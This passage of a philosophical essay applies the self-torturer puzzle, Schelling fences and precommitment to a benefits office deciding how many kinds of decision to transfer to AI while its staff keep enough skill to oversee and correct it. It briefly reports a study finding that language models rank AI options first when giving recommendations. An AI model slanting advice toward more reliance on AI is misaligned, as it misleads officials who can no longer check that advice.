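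Even if some exact number of transfers would leave the staff unable to cope, Tenenbaum and Raffman can keep most of their account. Their third condition holds if nobody could know that a particular refusal was the necessary one. They would then have to resist the suggestion that the office should estimate the risk at each step and stop when the risk outweighs the savings.

### Andreou's categories

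Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, agrees that the self-torturer's preferences may be rational and that he must stop at a setting he likes less than another. But she thinks rationality can require more than stopping at an acceptable setting. If he finds setting 0 satisfactory but would find setting 20 great, stopping at 0 would seem irrational.

Andreou distinguishes two ways of judging options. Relational appraisals rank options against one another, as preferences do. Categorial appraisals put each option in a category, such as "terrible", "satisfactory" or "great". The self-torturer's preferences are cyclic, but his categorial appraisals need not be. As the settings rise, they might go from satisfactory to great and then down to terrible. When, for every option he has, there is another he prefers, Andreou would have him settle on one that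 falls squarely in the highest category available. If all his options were either bad or terrible, he could settle on a bad one.

Andreou (2023) uses the distinction in *Instrumental Rationality Revamped*, a chapter of her book *Choosing Well*, to explain why rationality sometimes calls for restraint. The self-torturer shows restraint when he settles on a setting even though he prefers the next one, in order to avoid an unnecessarily low category. The boundaries between categories are vague. Thoma (2024) explains in *Preferences* that no single advance takes the self-torturer from a clearly good setting to a merely okay one, since he would presumably prefer to stay put if it did. The requirement therefore has to apply to his series of choices as a whole.

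This view gives the office less room to stop early. Suppose the office stopped after five transfers, with modest savings and a staff that could still do nearly everything. Tenenbaum and Raffman would not object if the office wanted only modest savings. But if the officials judged five transfers satisfactory and 40 great, Andreou would say that they had stopped too soon.

Tenenbaum (2023), in *Rational Powers in Interaction*, replies that categories make sense within a single end. One restaurant's food may be superb and another's pretty good, and this can help him decide what to settle for when he can't afford the best meal along with everything else he wants. He doubts that people can grade whole combinations of ends in the same way, and asks what such grades would rest on. His self-torturer instead adjusts each end until the two fit together, perhaps to "a significant amount of money" and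 "just a little pain", and stops where he achieves both. Tenenbaum allows that the difference from Andreou might be mostly one of notation. It could matter a good deal in an office, where the officials might agree that the savings at 40 are large and the staff's abilities adequate, and still disagree about whether 40 is great overall, especially if some answer for the budget and others for claimants.

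Thoma argues that someone can avoid the bad endings without categories, by looking at all his preferences together. She suggests a rule from tournament theory, which is never to end with a covered option. One option covers another if you prefer it to that option and to everything that option beats. Alex, who pays for three swaps and gets his own type of computer back, ends with a covered option, because having the same computer and all his money covers it. In the office, 40 transfers would probably cover 100, because the officials prefer 40 to 100 and to anything that 100 beats, such as 99. The rule always leaves at least one option, but it may leave several.

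Andreou also questions top-down irrationality. Perhaps someone who keeps putting off her life's main project is irrational at every minute, even though nothing she does in that minute is irrational, because she is in the middle of frittering away her life. Tenenbaum replies that frittering away a life isn't like crossing a street, which you can be doing even if you never reach the other side. If she mends her ways, she wasn't frittering her life away, so while she watches television it isn't settled whether she is. If Andreou is right, the officials who approve the 70th transfer may already be giving up control of the office, and an auditor can say so at that point. If Tenenbaum is right, whether they are giving up control may depend on what they and their successors do next.

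Budolfson asks how anyone would know which category he was in. Early in the best category, things are still improving and the self-torturer can't yet tell that he has reached it. Stopping there may be a mistake, although Andreou would allow it. Budolfson advises going on until you can tell that you are past the best point, and then stopping. He compares this to a game in which someone secretly draws a number between 1 and 1,000. Each day you stay in, you win $10,000 if the number is greater than the number of days so far, and otherwise you lose $100. You should stay in until your first loss, when you can tell that you have just passed the best point.

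That is good advice when going slightly too far costs $100 and you find out at once. An office can't count on finding out, because its staff would have to notice that they were missing the AI's mistakes, and they are losing the ability to notice mistakes. Missed mistakes may leave no trace for months, during which the office could make several more transfers. The director has good reason to stop while she is still unsure whether 40 is in the best category, provided the savings are already worth having.

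### Holding 40 against 41

On all these views, the director may stop at 40 if 40 is acceptable, and the office must stop somewhere. None of them gives her a reason to stay at 40 rather than move to 41. If 41 is also acceptable, an office that moves there and stops has done nothing wrong, like the woman who planned to stop at 25 but stopped at 26.

Over the whole series of transfers, the office must keep people able to direct and correct its decisions. This too is a standard, not a bright line. If the office wrote only this standard into its rules, officials could truthfully say at each transfer that accepting it would not breach the rule, until the office was plainly no longer meeting the standard. A single transfer can, however, breach a rule that sets a number or names a class of decisions.

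People often stop in time without setting a numerical limit. Tenenbaum and Raffman give the example of surfing the web during a break from an important memo. One more second never matters, yet you stop with enough time to finish, without using any special technique to choose the moment. They suppose that some brute psychological mechanism causes you to stop at that moment but doesn't justify stopping then. An office has no such mechanism. Unless somebody proposes refusing it, the next transfer goes ahead because it saves money. A rule that sets the limit at 40 can make the office stop, as the mechanism does for a person. The vague project justifies stopping somewhere near 40, and the exact number needs no justification of its own.

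This is a good argument for adopting an arbitrary line, but it doesn't show that the office should keep the line when somebody proposes 41. Tenenbaum and Raffman would let it reconsider. To defend a fixed rule, the director needs the further premise that reopening the limit would itself be harmful or dangerous. Reopening it could disrupt staff, and an office that has already raised its limit three times has reason to fear the slide that Bratman predicts. Besides resolving to stop at 40, such an office could act now to make the 41st transfer harder to approve.

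## Committing in advance to an arbitrary stopping point

If the director merely plans to stop at 40 transfers, the plan will not make the 41st any less attractive when the supplier offers it. Precommitment changes this by acting in advance to remove, penalise or rule out a later choice. For example, the office could sign an agreement to pay its caseworkers a large bonus if it ever makes a 41st transfer. If the bonus is larger than the savings from that transfer, the director can turn it down for that reason alone.

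The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes milder and stronger ways of committing in advance. In a milder case, a woman who keeps spending money she means to save for retirement can join a scheme at work that puts part of her pay into a fund. She must pay a penalty to withdraw money and must give a month's notice to leave, so she can still change her mind, but doing so may no longer seem worthwhile. In a stronger case, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens without letting them lure him into danger, so he has his companions tie him to the mast and tells them to resist his attempts to get free.

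### Devices and resoluteness

Andreou (2022), in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, contrasts devices that penalise or remove your other options with resoluteness, a willingness to stick to a plan even when you believe it conflicts with what you now prefer. If resoluteness can be rational, such devices may be needlessly roundabout, since you could just resolve to stop and then stop. You might need a device only to make up for being irrationally irresolute.

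The philosophers Edward McClennen and David Gauthier argue that resoluteness can be rational. They think a rational person follows whichever way of deliberating best serves her concerns, even if it doesn't always lead her to choose the best action at each moment. So the self-torturer should choose a setting and stick to it. Their view also implies that you should drink Kavka's toxin if you did well to form the intention to drink it, and philosophers who find that absurd count it against the view.

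Andreou argues that someone who hasn't bound herself to stop may still really want to, and so needn't be a hypocrite. A suitable device can be hard to find or set up, and she may put off arranging one just as she puts off stopping. The office could easily put off negotiating the caseworkers' bonus, since that takes work and waiting until after one more transfer does no noticeable harm.

### Gandhi and the pills

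In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2012) imagines somebody offering Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die. But he accepts $1 million to take a pill that would reduce his reluctance to murder by only 1%, since a man with 99% of Gandhi's reluctance is unlikely to kill anybody, and he can give the money to charity. Then he gets the same offer again and again.

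Original Gandhi might decide to take five pills and stop, because 95% may be the lowest level at which he can be sure of still acting as a pacifist. But the decision about the sixth pill is made by the man he has become, whom Alexander calls 95%-Gandhi and who cares slightly less about pacifism. Alexander supposes that each Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5% more murderous, but no more. So 95%-Gandhi wants to stop at 90%, and when he gets there he wants to stop at 85%. Each new line is sensible given his values at the time, yet he ends up killing everyone in sight.

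The self-torturer's preferences form a loop, but they never change. At setting 300 he still thinks that 1,000 would be a disaster, just as he did at 0. Gandhi's preferences could contain no loop at any stage, while the number of pills he most wants to take keeps going up. McClennen's argument is therefore harder to apply to him. The way of deliberating that best serves 95%-Gandhi's current concerns may let him take five more pills.

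Alexander suggests that before taking any pills, Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. He calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the Schelling point, a choice that people settle on because it stands out. Both methods rely on Gandhi still caring about his word or his possessions, which he may do even as the pills make him less reluctant to kill. If the pills also weakened his respect for oaths, he would have to rely on the arrangement with his friend.

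The forfeit also has to be large enough. Losing possessions worth $2 million to him would deter 95%-Gandhi if he considered only the next pill, but he wants five more, which would bring him $5 million. The office's penalty has the same weakness if it pays the bonus only once. No penalty would remain after the 41st transfer to discourage the 42nd, so officials who foresaw twenty more years of savings, or twenty more transfers, might pay the bonus and continue.

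### When delegation works like the pills

Alexander says real slippery slopes resemble the example if each change in the rules also changes our opinion about how the rules should change. Delegation meets this condition if each transfer shifts the judgement of whoever decides on the next one towards delegating more.

Losing skill could make each further transfer of decisions to AI look safer than it is. An official who has spent years on rent claims can read a sample of the AI's decisions and tell whether they are any good. Her successor, who has never decided a claim, has to rely on the number of mistakes people report. As fewer people can spot mistakes, that number falls, and the AI appears to be improving. Officials who knew they had lost the skill might become more cautious, so the effect depends on their taking the lack of reported mistakes as evidence that the AI is doing well. *Intelligent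 AI Delegation* warns of a future in which a person can delegate but can't accurately judge the outcome, and proposes giving people some tasks purely to maintain their skills, even though this is slightly less efficient.

There is some evidence that skill can decline quickly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres. The study compared colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it for routine use. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The study was not randomised, and a different mix of patients or the time of year might explain some of the fall. It also measured how well doctors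 did the task, not how well they judged whether to rely on AI. But a doctor who finds fewer adenomas is presumably also less likely to notice when the AI has missed one.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model how skill and reliance might affect each other. A learner has skill θ, between 0 and 1, and delegates a share *p* of her tasks to an AI whose skill is θₐ. In their main version, with dots for rates of change, the equations are:

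θ̇ = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − *p*)(1 − θ) − Δ*p*θ]

*ṗ* = κ*p*(1 − *p*)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the first equation, her skill grows with the tasks she does herself and decays with those she delegates, and Δ sets the strength of the decay. In the second, (1 − θ)² measures how badly she performs and (1 − θₐ)² how badly the AI does. She delegates more whenever the AI performs better than she does, at a speed set by κ. The model has two stable outcomes, full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation. Two learners who start with almost the same skill and reliance can end at opposite extremes. A more capable AI increases the range of starting points that lead to total skill loss and makes delegation look beneficial for longer.

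With *p* fixed, the split disappears and skill settles at (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p* + Δ*p*). If Δ is 2, Huang and Vishnoi's default, the learner's skill would settle at about 0.43 with delegation fixed at 40%, and about 0.42 with it fixed at 41%. So the model supports having a fixed limit, but gives no special reason to choose 40% over 41%. Huang and Vishnoi intend it to show general patterns and did not calibrate it to real behaviour, so these numbers are not a basis for setting an actual limit.

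The learner in the model also differs from Gandhi. An outside evaluator scores all the work, so she is right about whether she or the AI is doing better, and she delegates more because her own work has become worse. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) makes the same point about real decisions to delegate. Each may be justified because the AI does the work better at the time, even though together they widen the gap. The office could slide in this way even if its officials' judgement never deteriorated. By the 60th transfer, their staff might be able to do so little that the officials would be correct to let the AI take over the next kind of decision. A limit set at 40 would have kept them out of that situation.

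How often any of this happens is uncertain. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) proposes a similar loop between delegation and declining ability. Evidence supports each part of the loop, according to the paper, but nobody has tested the whole loop by following people over time.

Officials might also ask an AI whether to delegate further. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models repeatedly ranked AI options first when asked for recommendations in several areas, such as what to study or invest in. Its experiments didn't test delegation in public agencies, and a constant bias would not by itself make the advice worse with each transfer. But officials who could no longer check the advice would have less basis for questioning it.

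### Treating one choice as a precedent

The psychiatrist George Ainslie's explanation of how people can bind themselves without a friend or a contract starts from how they discount the future. The value of a reward rises steeply as it gets close, so a small reward can overtake a larger, later one just before the small one arrives. Suppose you value a reward at its size divided by one plus the delay in days. Ten days ahead, a treat of size 50 is worth 50/11, or about 4.5, to you, and a benefit of size 90 that comes a day later is worth 90/12, or 7.5, so you intend to wait for the benefit. On the day itself, the treat is worth 50 and the benefit only 90/2, or 45, so you take the treat.

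Ainslie thinks you can avoid giving in by treating today's choice as a precedent. Suppose you will face the same choice again in two days and expect to do then whatever you do now. Taking the treat both times is worth 50 + 50/3, or about 66.7, while waiting both times is worth 45 + 90/4, or 67.5, so you wait now. A personal rule groups choices in this way, and it works only while you believe that giving in today makes giving in later more likely.

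That belief is easy to evade if the rule is vague. Someone who has resolved to drink moderately can decide that tonight's third glass still counts as moderate, whereas any glass breaks a resolution not to drink at all. Ainslie calls this kind of limit a bright line, and points out that people who overeat can't use the same one, because they can't give up food. Alexander's example is a computer game that he wants to stop playing at midnight. If he compares stopping at midnight with stopping at 12:10, he will always choose another ten minutes. But he can see the choice as between stopping at midnight and probably playing all night, because no later time stands out as midnight does, and at 12:01 he would find it harder to commit to stopping at 12:10.

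The office's savings show up in this year's budget and its loss of skill some years later, so its officials may face the kind of temptation Ainslie describes as well as Quinn's puzzle. They would find it harder to make an exception "just this once" to "no more than 40" than to "no more than is prudent". A limit of 40 would also be harder to breach than one of 43, which is just as arbitrary but much less conspicuous. A rule can still fail if people deceive themselves about whether they have kept it. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, show how self-serving distortions of memory and attribution limit self-control. An office can at least record every exception and the reason for it, so that officials cannot later misremember how many they made.

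### Drawing the number at random

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh suggests that someone who can't tell where it would be best to stop could pick a point at random within a safe region. The director thinks anywhere from 40 to 70 would be reasonable, so she could draw one of those 31 numbers from a hat. If she drew 52, a supplier could not criticize her reasons for choosing 52 over the other numbers, because she would not have chosen it for a reason. Nor could anyone suspect her of choosing it to protect a particular department.

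MacIntosh's method would be enough if the office were indifferent between the numbers, as someone might be between two identical tins of soup. But the office prefers 53 to 52, so it also needs resoluteness or a penalty to keep it from going past the number it draws or drawing again. The range the director draws from also has to be safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports MacIntosh's view that the idea of an unacceptable situation is important in the self-torturer's case and needs more attention. If the director isn't sure that 70 transfers would be acceptable, she can leave the top of the range out of the hat. She still has to use judgement, but she doesn't need to know exactly where the danger begins.

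### How the slope can return

Rizzo and Whitman (2003), in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, consider arbitrary stopping rules as a remedy for slippery slopes in law and politics. Like the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, they study how accepting one decision makes a later one more likely. Their example is the execution of murderers with intellectual disabilities. Courts that compare each defendant with the last one might gradually move the boundary a long way. To prevent this, a society might allow courts to impose the death penalty only on murderers with an IQ of 71 or more. IQ is only a rough guide to what matters, and no score is clearly the right one, but courts could apply the number without comparing cases.

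Rizzo and Whitman warn that the slope may then return when people discuss the rule itself. Somebody asks why one IQ point should make such a difference, and the society lowers the limit by a point, then by another. They also give the example of a student who wants to take an exam late. If the teacher won't make an exception to the rule, the student can argue that the rule should include an exception for cases like his. In the office, a supplier who has given up asking for a 41st transfer under a limit of 40 may ask for a limit of 41. The rule was easy to set because it was arbitrary, but people may also be less determined to keep it for that reason.

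Rizzo and Whitman also cite the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between reasonable and effective stopping points. A rule against experiments on embryos after fourteen days may be effective because it is clear, although there is little moral difference between the fourteenth day and the fifteenth. A better-reasoned distinction can be harder to maintain if people disagree about how to apply it. The office's limit of 40 could also be effective without being the limit that best tracks the loss of skill. But an effective limit still needs some protection from people who want to revise it, and their other remedies include requiring a supermajority or placing the burden of persuasion on one side.

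### Rigidity and missed savings

A line that nobody can move may keep the office from doing things it should do. Suppose that 60 transfers would have been safe and that each saves $200,000 a year. By stopping at 40, the office gives up $4 million every year, and claimants may wait longer for their money. Precommitment makes this problem worse than a plan would, because officials who learned they had been too cautious would face a penalty for correcting the mistake.

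The missed savings are easy to put in a budget. Richard Ngo (2026), in *economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, argues that the short-term benefits of efficiency tend to be measurable, while the longer-term benefits of not having to rely on others are hard to capture in economic frameworks. An office that counted only what it could measure would therefore tend to set its limit too high or abandon it too soon. The director still has to estimate the harm of being unable to correct the AI and compare it with the savings, because Ngo's argument doesn't show that the unmeasured benefits are worth $4 million a year.

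A LessWrong post, *Schelling Fences versus Marginal Thinking* (2019), recommends fences for values that are hard to measure or slow to give feedback, which fits the office well. But it advises against them in volatile conditions, and AI is changing quickly. It also suggests deciding what it would take to break a rule when you choose it. The director could combine this with the idea behind the retirement scheme and let the office raise its limit only after a year's notice. The delay would prevent exceptions made "just this once" but still let the office respond to a much better system.

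Officials can also get around a numerical limit by changing how they count. If they merge rent increases and changes of address into one "kind" of decision, they can transfer another kind to AI and stay at 40. The director would have to fix the list of kinds along with the limit.

### Why bind oneself here?

One commenter on the LessWrong post objected that such a rule enforces what you used to value without preventing your values from changing, so it just hurts the person you become. Rizzo and Whitman discuss a related charge, that slippery slope arguments favour today's point of view over tomorrow's. They reply that present decisions affect which values people will hold later, and that we needn't be indifferent to the result. The commenter's objection doesn't apply to the pills after Gandhi's fifth, because a limit of five stops him from taking them and so prevents any further change in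 his values. The office's limit would work similarly if caseworkers kept their skills by deciding the other 60 kinds of claim.

The charge has more force where later officials have learned something. Original Gandhi has reason to distrust 95%-Gandhi because a pill rather than an argument changed his mind. An official who has watched the AI make 40 kinds of decision may want to continue because she can no longer see its mistakes, or because it makes very few. She would report few mistakes in both cases. The office therefore has a good reason to bind her only if it can't easily find out which explanation is true, and that reason is weaker if experienced people outside the office can recheck a sample of the AI's decisions by hand.

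Even if the director is justified in binding the office, the supplier can ask why she should bind it at 40 when 41 would save more and do no noticeable harm. He can say the same about 42, so she seems to face the original puzzle again, just at an earlier date. In one respect she does, because she still can't justify the exact number.

The director chooses only once, however, so she avoids the step-by-step comparisons that White blames for the self-torturer's trouble. A director asked to write down a single number from 0 to 100 would not be tempted to write 100, and any number in the reasonable range will do. This advantage lasts only as long as the limit is not reopened. If the office reconsiders its limit every month and may raise it by one each time, it again faces a series of small steps, and after five years it could have made all 60 remaining transfers.

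## The view that a best stopping point exists

A self-torturer who plans, pursues a vague project or binds himself in advance can go on preferring each setting to the one before, as long as he has a way to stop despite that preference. Defenders of orthodox choice theory think the preference itself is mistaken. They hold that some setting is best and that the step after it harms him more than it benefits him, even if he can't tell which step that is.

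### Some step must be a bad bargain

The blog post *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer* (2016) argues from averages that a best stopping point exists. Suppose 100 equal increases in pain, with 100 equal payments, are not worth taking as a package. Then the average increase in pain outweighs the average payment. If all the steps are equally good or bad, none is worth taking. If the early steps are worth taking, perhaps because money matters more to someone who has little of it, then at least the hundredth is not.

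The same reasoning works for the whole series. Let V(*k*) stand for how good it is for the man to be at setting *k* with the money he has earned by then. The difference between the two ends is the sum of the steps:

V(1000) − V(0) = [V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + … + [V(1000) − V(999)]

He thinks setting 1,000 is worse than setting 0, so the gains and losses from the individual steps add up to a negative total. At least one step must therefore have made him worse off, however small the steps are and however much the doctors pay.

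Budolfson points out that economists reason in this way about pollution. Allowing a little pollution benefits society, but the benefit of each further unit falls relative to its harm, and the best level is the one just before a further unit would do more harm than good. He suggests imagining the self-torturer breathing in a pollutant that is slightly irritating at first and agonising at high concentrations. Defenders of choice theory can say that if the textbook analysis is sound for a society, it is also sound for the self-torturer.

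The argument assumes that V exists, meaning that the man can place every combination of pain and money on a single scale. Tenenbaum doubts that desires have the kind of strengths a theory of rationality could use to build such a scale. Defenders of the orthodox view also have to explain why every step looks worth taking if at least one isn't.

### Settings that feel the same

In *Self torture and group beneficence*, Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997) set out to show where Quinn's argument goes wrong. They change the case so that the man tries the settings many times in different orders, describes each one as "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on, and then sees how often he used each description at each setting. In an illustration by Tenenbaum and Raffman, he calls one setting slightly painful in 96.3% of his reports and moderately painful in the other 3.7%. For the next setting,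 the figures are 96% and 4%. Arntzenius and McCarthy argue that he would be unreasonable not to treat this as evidence that the second setting hurts more. He should therefore expect slightly more pain there, and at some point the expected increase will no longer be worth the payment.

Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, go further and argue that Quinn's description contradicts itself. If setting 0 is painless and every setting feels the same as the next, then setting 1 is painless, and so is setting 2, and so on up to 1,000, which is supposed to be agony. They add that limited senses don't make every small change undetectable. A meter that shows only whole kilovolts will still change from 0 to 1 at some point if someone raises the voltage by tiny amounts.

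They do accept that the man might find two neighbouring settings identical when he compares only those two, because what he feels may depend on what he felt just before. For example, when he comes straight from setting 0, he might report "great pain" 51% of the time at 750 and 49% of the time at 751, but exactly half the time at both when he goes back and forth between them. His comparison would then show no difference, although there is one.

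Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the man may care only about how he feels right now, and that the words he would use at other times don't show that he feels a difference now. But he must live with the setting for the rest of his life. Over forty years, 0.3% of the time comes to about 44 days on which the pain is moderate instead of slight. He can weigh those days against $10,000 as he would in any ordinary trade-off, and he could reasonably reach different answers at different points in the series.

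The benefits office could look for a similar difference by planting mistakes among the AI's decisions and counting how many its staff find. If staff would find 96.3% before a transfer and 96% after it, the office would need more than 60,000 planted mistakes in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. So a supplier who says nobody will notice any loss may be right even if there is one.

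### Why every step looks worth taking

Voorhoeve and Binmore explain the appeal of each step by a shortcut people often use when options differ in more than one respect. If one option is better in every respect, they choose it. If the options are similar in one respect and clearly different in another, they ignore the first and decide by the second. They weigh one respect against another only if this doesn't settle the matter. The self-torturer finds the pain at neighbouring settings similar and the money different, so he decides by the money without asking whether $10,000 is worth the extra pain. When he compares setting 0 with setting 1,000, the pain is very different, and he decides by that.

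This shortcut saves effort and usually does no harm. But the psychologist Amos Tversky showed that it can give people cyclic preferences. He offered his subjects a series of options, each slightly better than the one before in the most important respect and clearly worse in another. They preferred each option to the next, but preferred the last to the first. When he told them this, they typically thought they had made a mistake somewhere. Officials at the office could make the same mistake if they see a definite sum saved and a staff that seems about as capable as before.

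To avoid it, Voorhoeve and Binmore propose that the self-torturer compare each setting with setting 0, in a scrambled order so that he never considers two similar settings in a row. For each one, he asks how much money he would need at setting 0 to be as happy as he would be at that setting. He might need $60,000 to give up moving to setting 11, but pay up to $50,000 to avoid moving to setting 749. The best setting is the one with the highest figure. He can then repeat the exercise with setting 1,000 as the baseline and reconsider any answers that conflict.

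Unlike Carlson's rule, this method gives every setting a number, so the resulting ranking can't contain a loop. Since any ranking made this way would lack a loop, the lack of one doesn't show that the original preferences were mistaken. Voorhoeve and Binmore have two other reasons to think they were mistaken: the man will end up badly if he acts on them, and they change when someone describes the same choices differently. Tenenbaum and Raffman could reply that he can avoid the bad ending by stopping, without changing any preference between neighbouring settings.

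### The shepherd's cairn

Elson defends the orthodox view by comparing the self-torturer with a shepherd, an example he takes from Richard Tuck. The shepherd wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path, before nightfall. No single stone seems to make the difference between a cairn and something that isn't one, so he can always put off fetching the next. If he keeps reasoning like this, he will never build the cairn.

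Elson then makes the case precise. John will get 200 units of value from a cairn of exactly 15 stones, and nothing from a smaller one. Moving each stone takes half an hour and loses him 4 units, because he misses an episode of his favourite television programme. He has ten hours, and once he starts he can't stop. He should watch television for two and a half hours and then build, which leaves him with 200 − 60 = 140 units. He can watch episodes until then and still finish the cairn, but one more would leave him too little time. John needs no plan or special permission to do this, since he only has to do what is best at each moment.

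In the original case, it is vague how many stones make a cairn. But if 20 stones are enough and 5 are not, it can't be true that removing a stone never makes a difference. Some philosophers think there is an exact minimum that nobody can know, while others think the minimum is indeterminate. Both reject the claim that no stone ever makes a difference, so the shepherd can't use it to justify waiting all day.

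According to Elson, the self-torturer faces the same problem with a different vague boundary, the point at which the added pain begins to outweigh the added money. In one precise illustration, Elson values the money at 5 times the setting and the pain at about 1.33 raised to the power of the setting, which makes 10 the best place to stop. With ordinary, vaguer preferences, there is a zone of settings that might be best. Below the zone the man clearly does better by going on, and above it he has clearly gone too far. Within it, no setting is clearly better than another. Elson concludes that the man should just pick one, as a donkey midway between two equally good bales of hay should pick a bale instead of starving.

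Asgeirsson objects that Quinn's case lacks an essential feature of the heap paradox. Someone who reaches the doubtful cases in that paradox has little reason to call the next pile a heap except that he called the previous one a heap. But the self-torturer can find that taking the money is better at each step without relying on what he decided at the last one. Asgeirsson adds that a logic that blocks the heap paradox by forbidding people to chain valid steps together would leave Quinn's argument intact.

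If Voorhoeve and Binmore are right, though, the man is likely to ignore the pain when he examines a step separately. Elson needs some such explanation because he sets aside the possibility that the increases are imperceptible. He admits that refusing $10,000 would be hard to justify if an increase made no felt difference. His argument is therefore strongest when combined with the evidence from repeated pain reports.

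If his conclusion applies to the office, the director may pick any number in the borderline zone. She also needn't agree with the supplier that 41 transfers would be better than 40, because that isn't clearly true within the zone.

### The best number for the office

Suppose each transfer saves the office one unit ($200,000) a year, but *n* transfers cost it *n*²/80 units a year because its staff find fewer of the AI's mistakes and would struggle more to take the work back. These invented figures show how a best stopping point can exist without being worth finding exactly.

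| Transfers | Saving | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 11.25 | 18.75 |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 31.25 | 18.75 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 125 | −25 |

The best number is 40. The first transfer costs 1/80 of a unit, and each one after that costs more than the last. The fortieth costs 79/80 and is just worth making. The forty-first costs 81/80 and leaves the office worse off by 1/80 of a unit, or $2,500 a year, which no official would notice.

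An office that stops at *n* instead of 40 loses (*n* − 40)²/80 units. If it misses by ten, it loses 1.25 units, or 6.25% of the best result. So the director can choose any line from 30 to 50 and keep nearly all the benefit, even though she can't justify choosing 43 over 42. But the loss grows with the square of the distance from 40, and at 70 transfers the office would keep only 8.75 units. A director who thought any line from 40 to 70 would do has good reason to make an estimate like this before she picks one.

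Moving the line slightly makes little difference because the harm rises smoothly. If the last person who understood appeals left after the 44th transfer, the harm might jump, and a line at 45 could be far worse than one at 43. The director would then have an ordinary reason to prefer 43, and that choice would no longer be arbitrary.

### One step, offered alone

The orthodox view conflicts with Non-Segmentation, since it counts the step from the best setting as a bad bargain even for someone who will never get another offer. Budolfson describes a case that makes this hard to accept. A kind technician starts you at what you know is your best setting, and your only choice is whether to advance one setting for another $10,000. It may seem permissible to accept even though you know you will be slightly worse off overall, because the loss seems insignificant and the money doesn't. He states a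 principle that would support accepting: it is rational to prefer one option to another if it is significantly better in some respect and not significantly worse in any. He expects many people to reject this principle because it would also permit every step on the way to agony.

Someone who accepts that the setting is best has already accepted that the extra pain outweighs the money. If she still feels that the pain is too slight to matter, she may be using the shortcut that Tversky studied. To accept this reply, she must give up a strong intuition, but she loses very little by doing so. In the office's case, suppose a law allows a 41st transfer but forbids a 42nd. Under orthodox theory, the director should refuse the 41st, and on the invented figures, accepting it would cost the office $2,500 a year.

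### The smoker

The harm from smoking may not grow in the way these arguments require. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe people who think that no amount of pleasure from smoking makes up for disease and early death, yet who always prefer to smoke the next cigarette. If each cigarette adds a little damage to the lungs, a smoker may be able to find a point at which further damage outweighs further pleasure. But if each cigarette has the same small, independent chance of causing the mutation that leads to cancer, gives the same pleasure, and her preferences are stable, she faces the same choice with every cigarette. Orthodox theory then seems to allow her only two policies, always smoking and never smoking.

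Tenenbaum and Raffman think this is too strict, because someone can rationally smoke a few cigarettes and then quit to avoid unduly endangering her life. They raise the same objection for parents who skip the child's car seat on one short trip and drivers who speed slightly to reach a meeting on time.

The office could face risks of this kind as well as a gradual loss of skill. Suppose each transfer saves one unit a year and carries a separate 0.1% yearly chance of a failure that costs 800 units. The expected yearly cost of a transfer is 0.8 units, less than it saves, so the office should make all 100. It would then have about a 9.5% chance each year of at least one failure. Officials who find that unacceptable could decide that a failure is worse than they thought, but if it costs more than 1,000 units, no transfer is worth making. On these assumptions, the office has no orthodox reason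 to stop at 40.

An orthodox theorist can reply that such cases are rare. Two failures in one year might be more than twice as bad as one, which would make later transfers worse than earlier ones. Kinds of decision also differ, so the office could transfer those whose savings exceed their risks and keep the rest, without needing an arbitrary number. Even so, the orthodox view supports stopping partway through a series of similar transfers only if transfers become less worthwhile as the office makes more. Loss of skill might have that effect, but someone has to show that it does.

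### When the cost is uncertain

No real office would know its costs were *n*²/80. Suppose the director thinks they are twice as high, *n*²/40, or half as high, *n*²/160. With high costs, the best number is 20, which gains 10 units, while 40 gains nothing. With low costs, the best number is 80, which gains 40 units, while 40 gains 30. A line at 40 forfeits 10 units in either case. Any other line would forfeit more than 10 in one of the two cases, so 40 suits a director who wants to keep her largest possible shortfall to a minimum.

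If she instead wants the highest expected gain and thinks the two cases equally likely, she should choose 32. The average loss is then *n*²/64, and the expected gain is 16 units at 32 and 15 at 40. So uncertainty alone can justify a somewhat lower line, but a much lower one needs a further reason, such as that overshooting is harder to undo than stopping short.

Suppose the office is planning for ten years and will learn the true cost after one. If it can undo transfers freely, it should start at 32, because it can move to 20 or 80 when the year ends. If it can add transfers but never undo them, starting at 21 gives the highest expected gain. The lower start is better because an office that starts at 21 loses some savings for one year if costs turn out to be low, while one that starts at 40 gains nothing in any of the ten years if costs turn out to be high.

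This calculation assumes that the office will learn its true costs whatever number it chooses. If it can learn them only by making more transfers, a low line also has the disadvantage of keeping it from finding out.

### Going on until you can tell

Budolfson thinks the self-torturer has to learn in roughly this way, so advice to stop near the best setting is of little use to him, whichever theory it comes from. He is instead advised to go on until he can tell that he has passed the best setting, and then stop. He may have to go through much of the series before he knows enough to tell.

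This can work well if the costs are again *n*²/80. Suppose the officials can tell that things have got worse once the net gain has fallen one unit below its peak, which happens at the 49th transfer. If they stop there, they lose only about 5% of the best result, and they don't have to estimate the costs in advance.

The advice works less well if the signs come late. Suppose the office makes ten transfers a year, and the mistakes that would have warned it at 49 transfers surface two years later. By then it has made 69, and its net gain is about 9.5 units, less than half of what it could have had. It loses the difference for a few years if it can take work back, and permanently if it can't.

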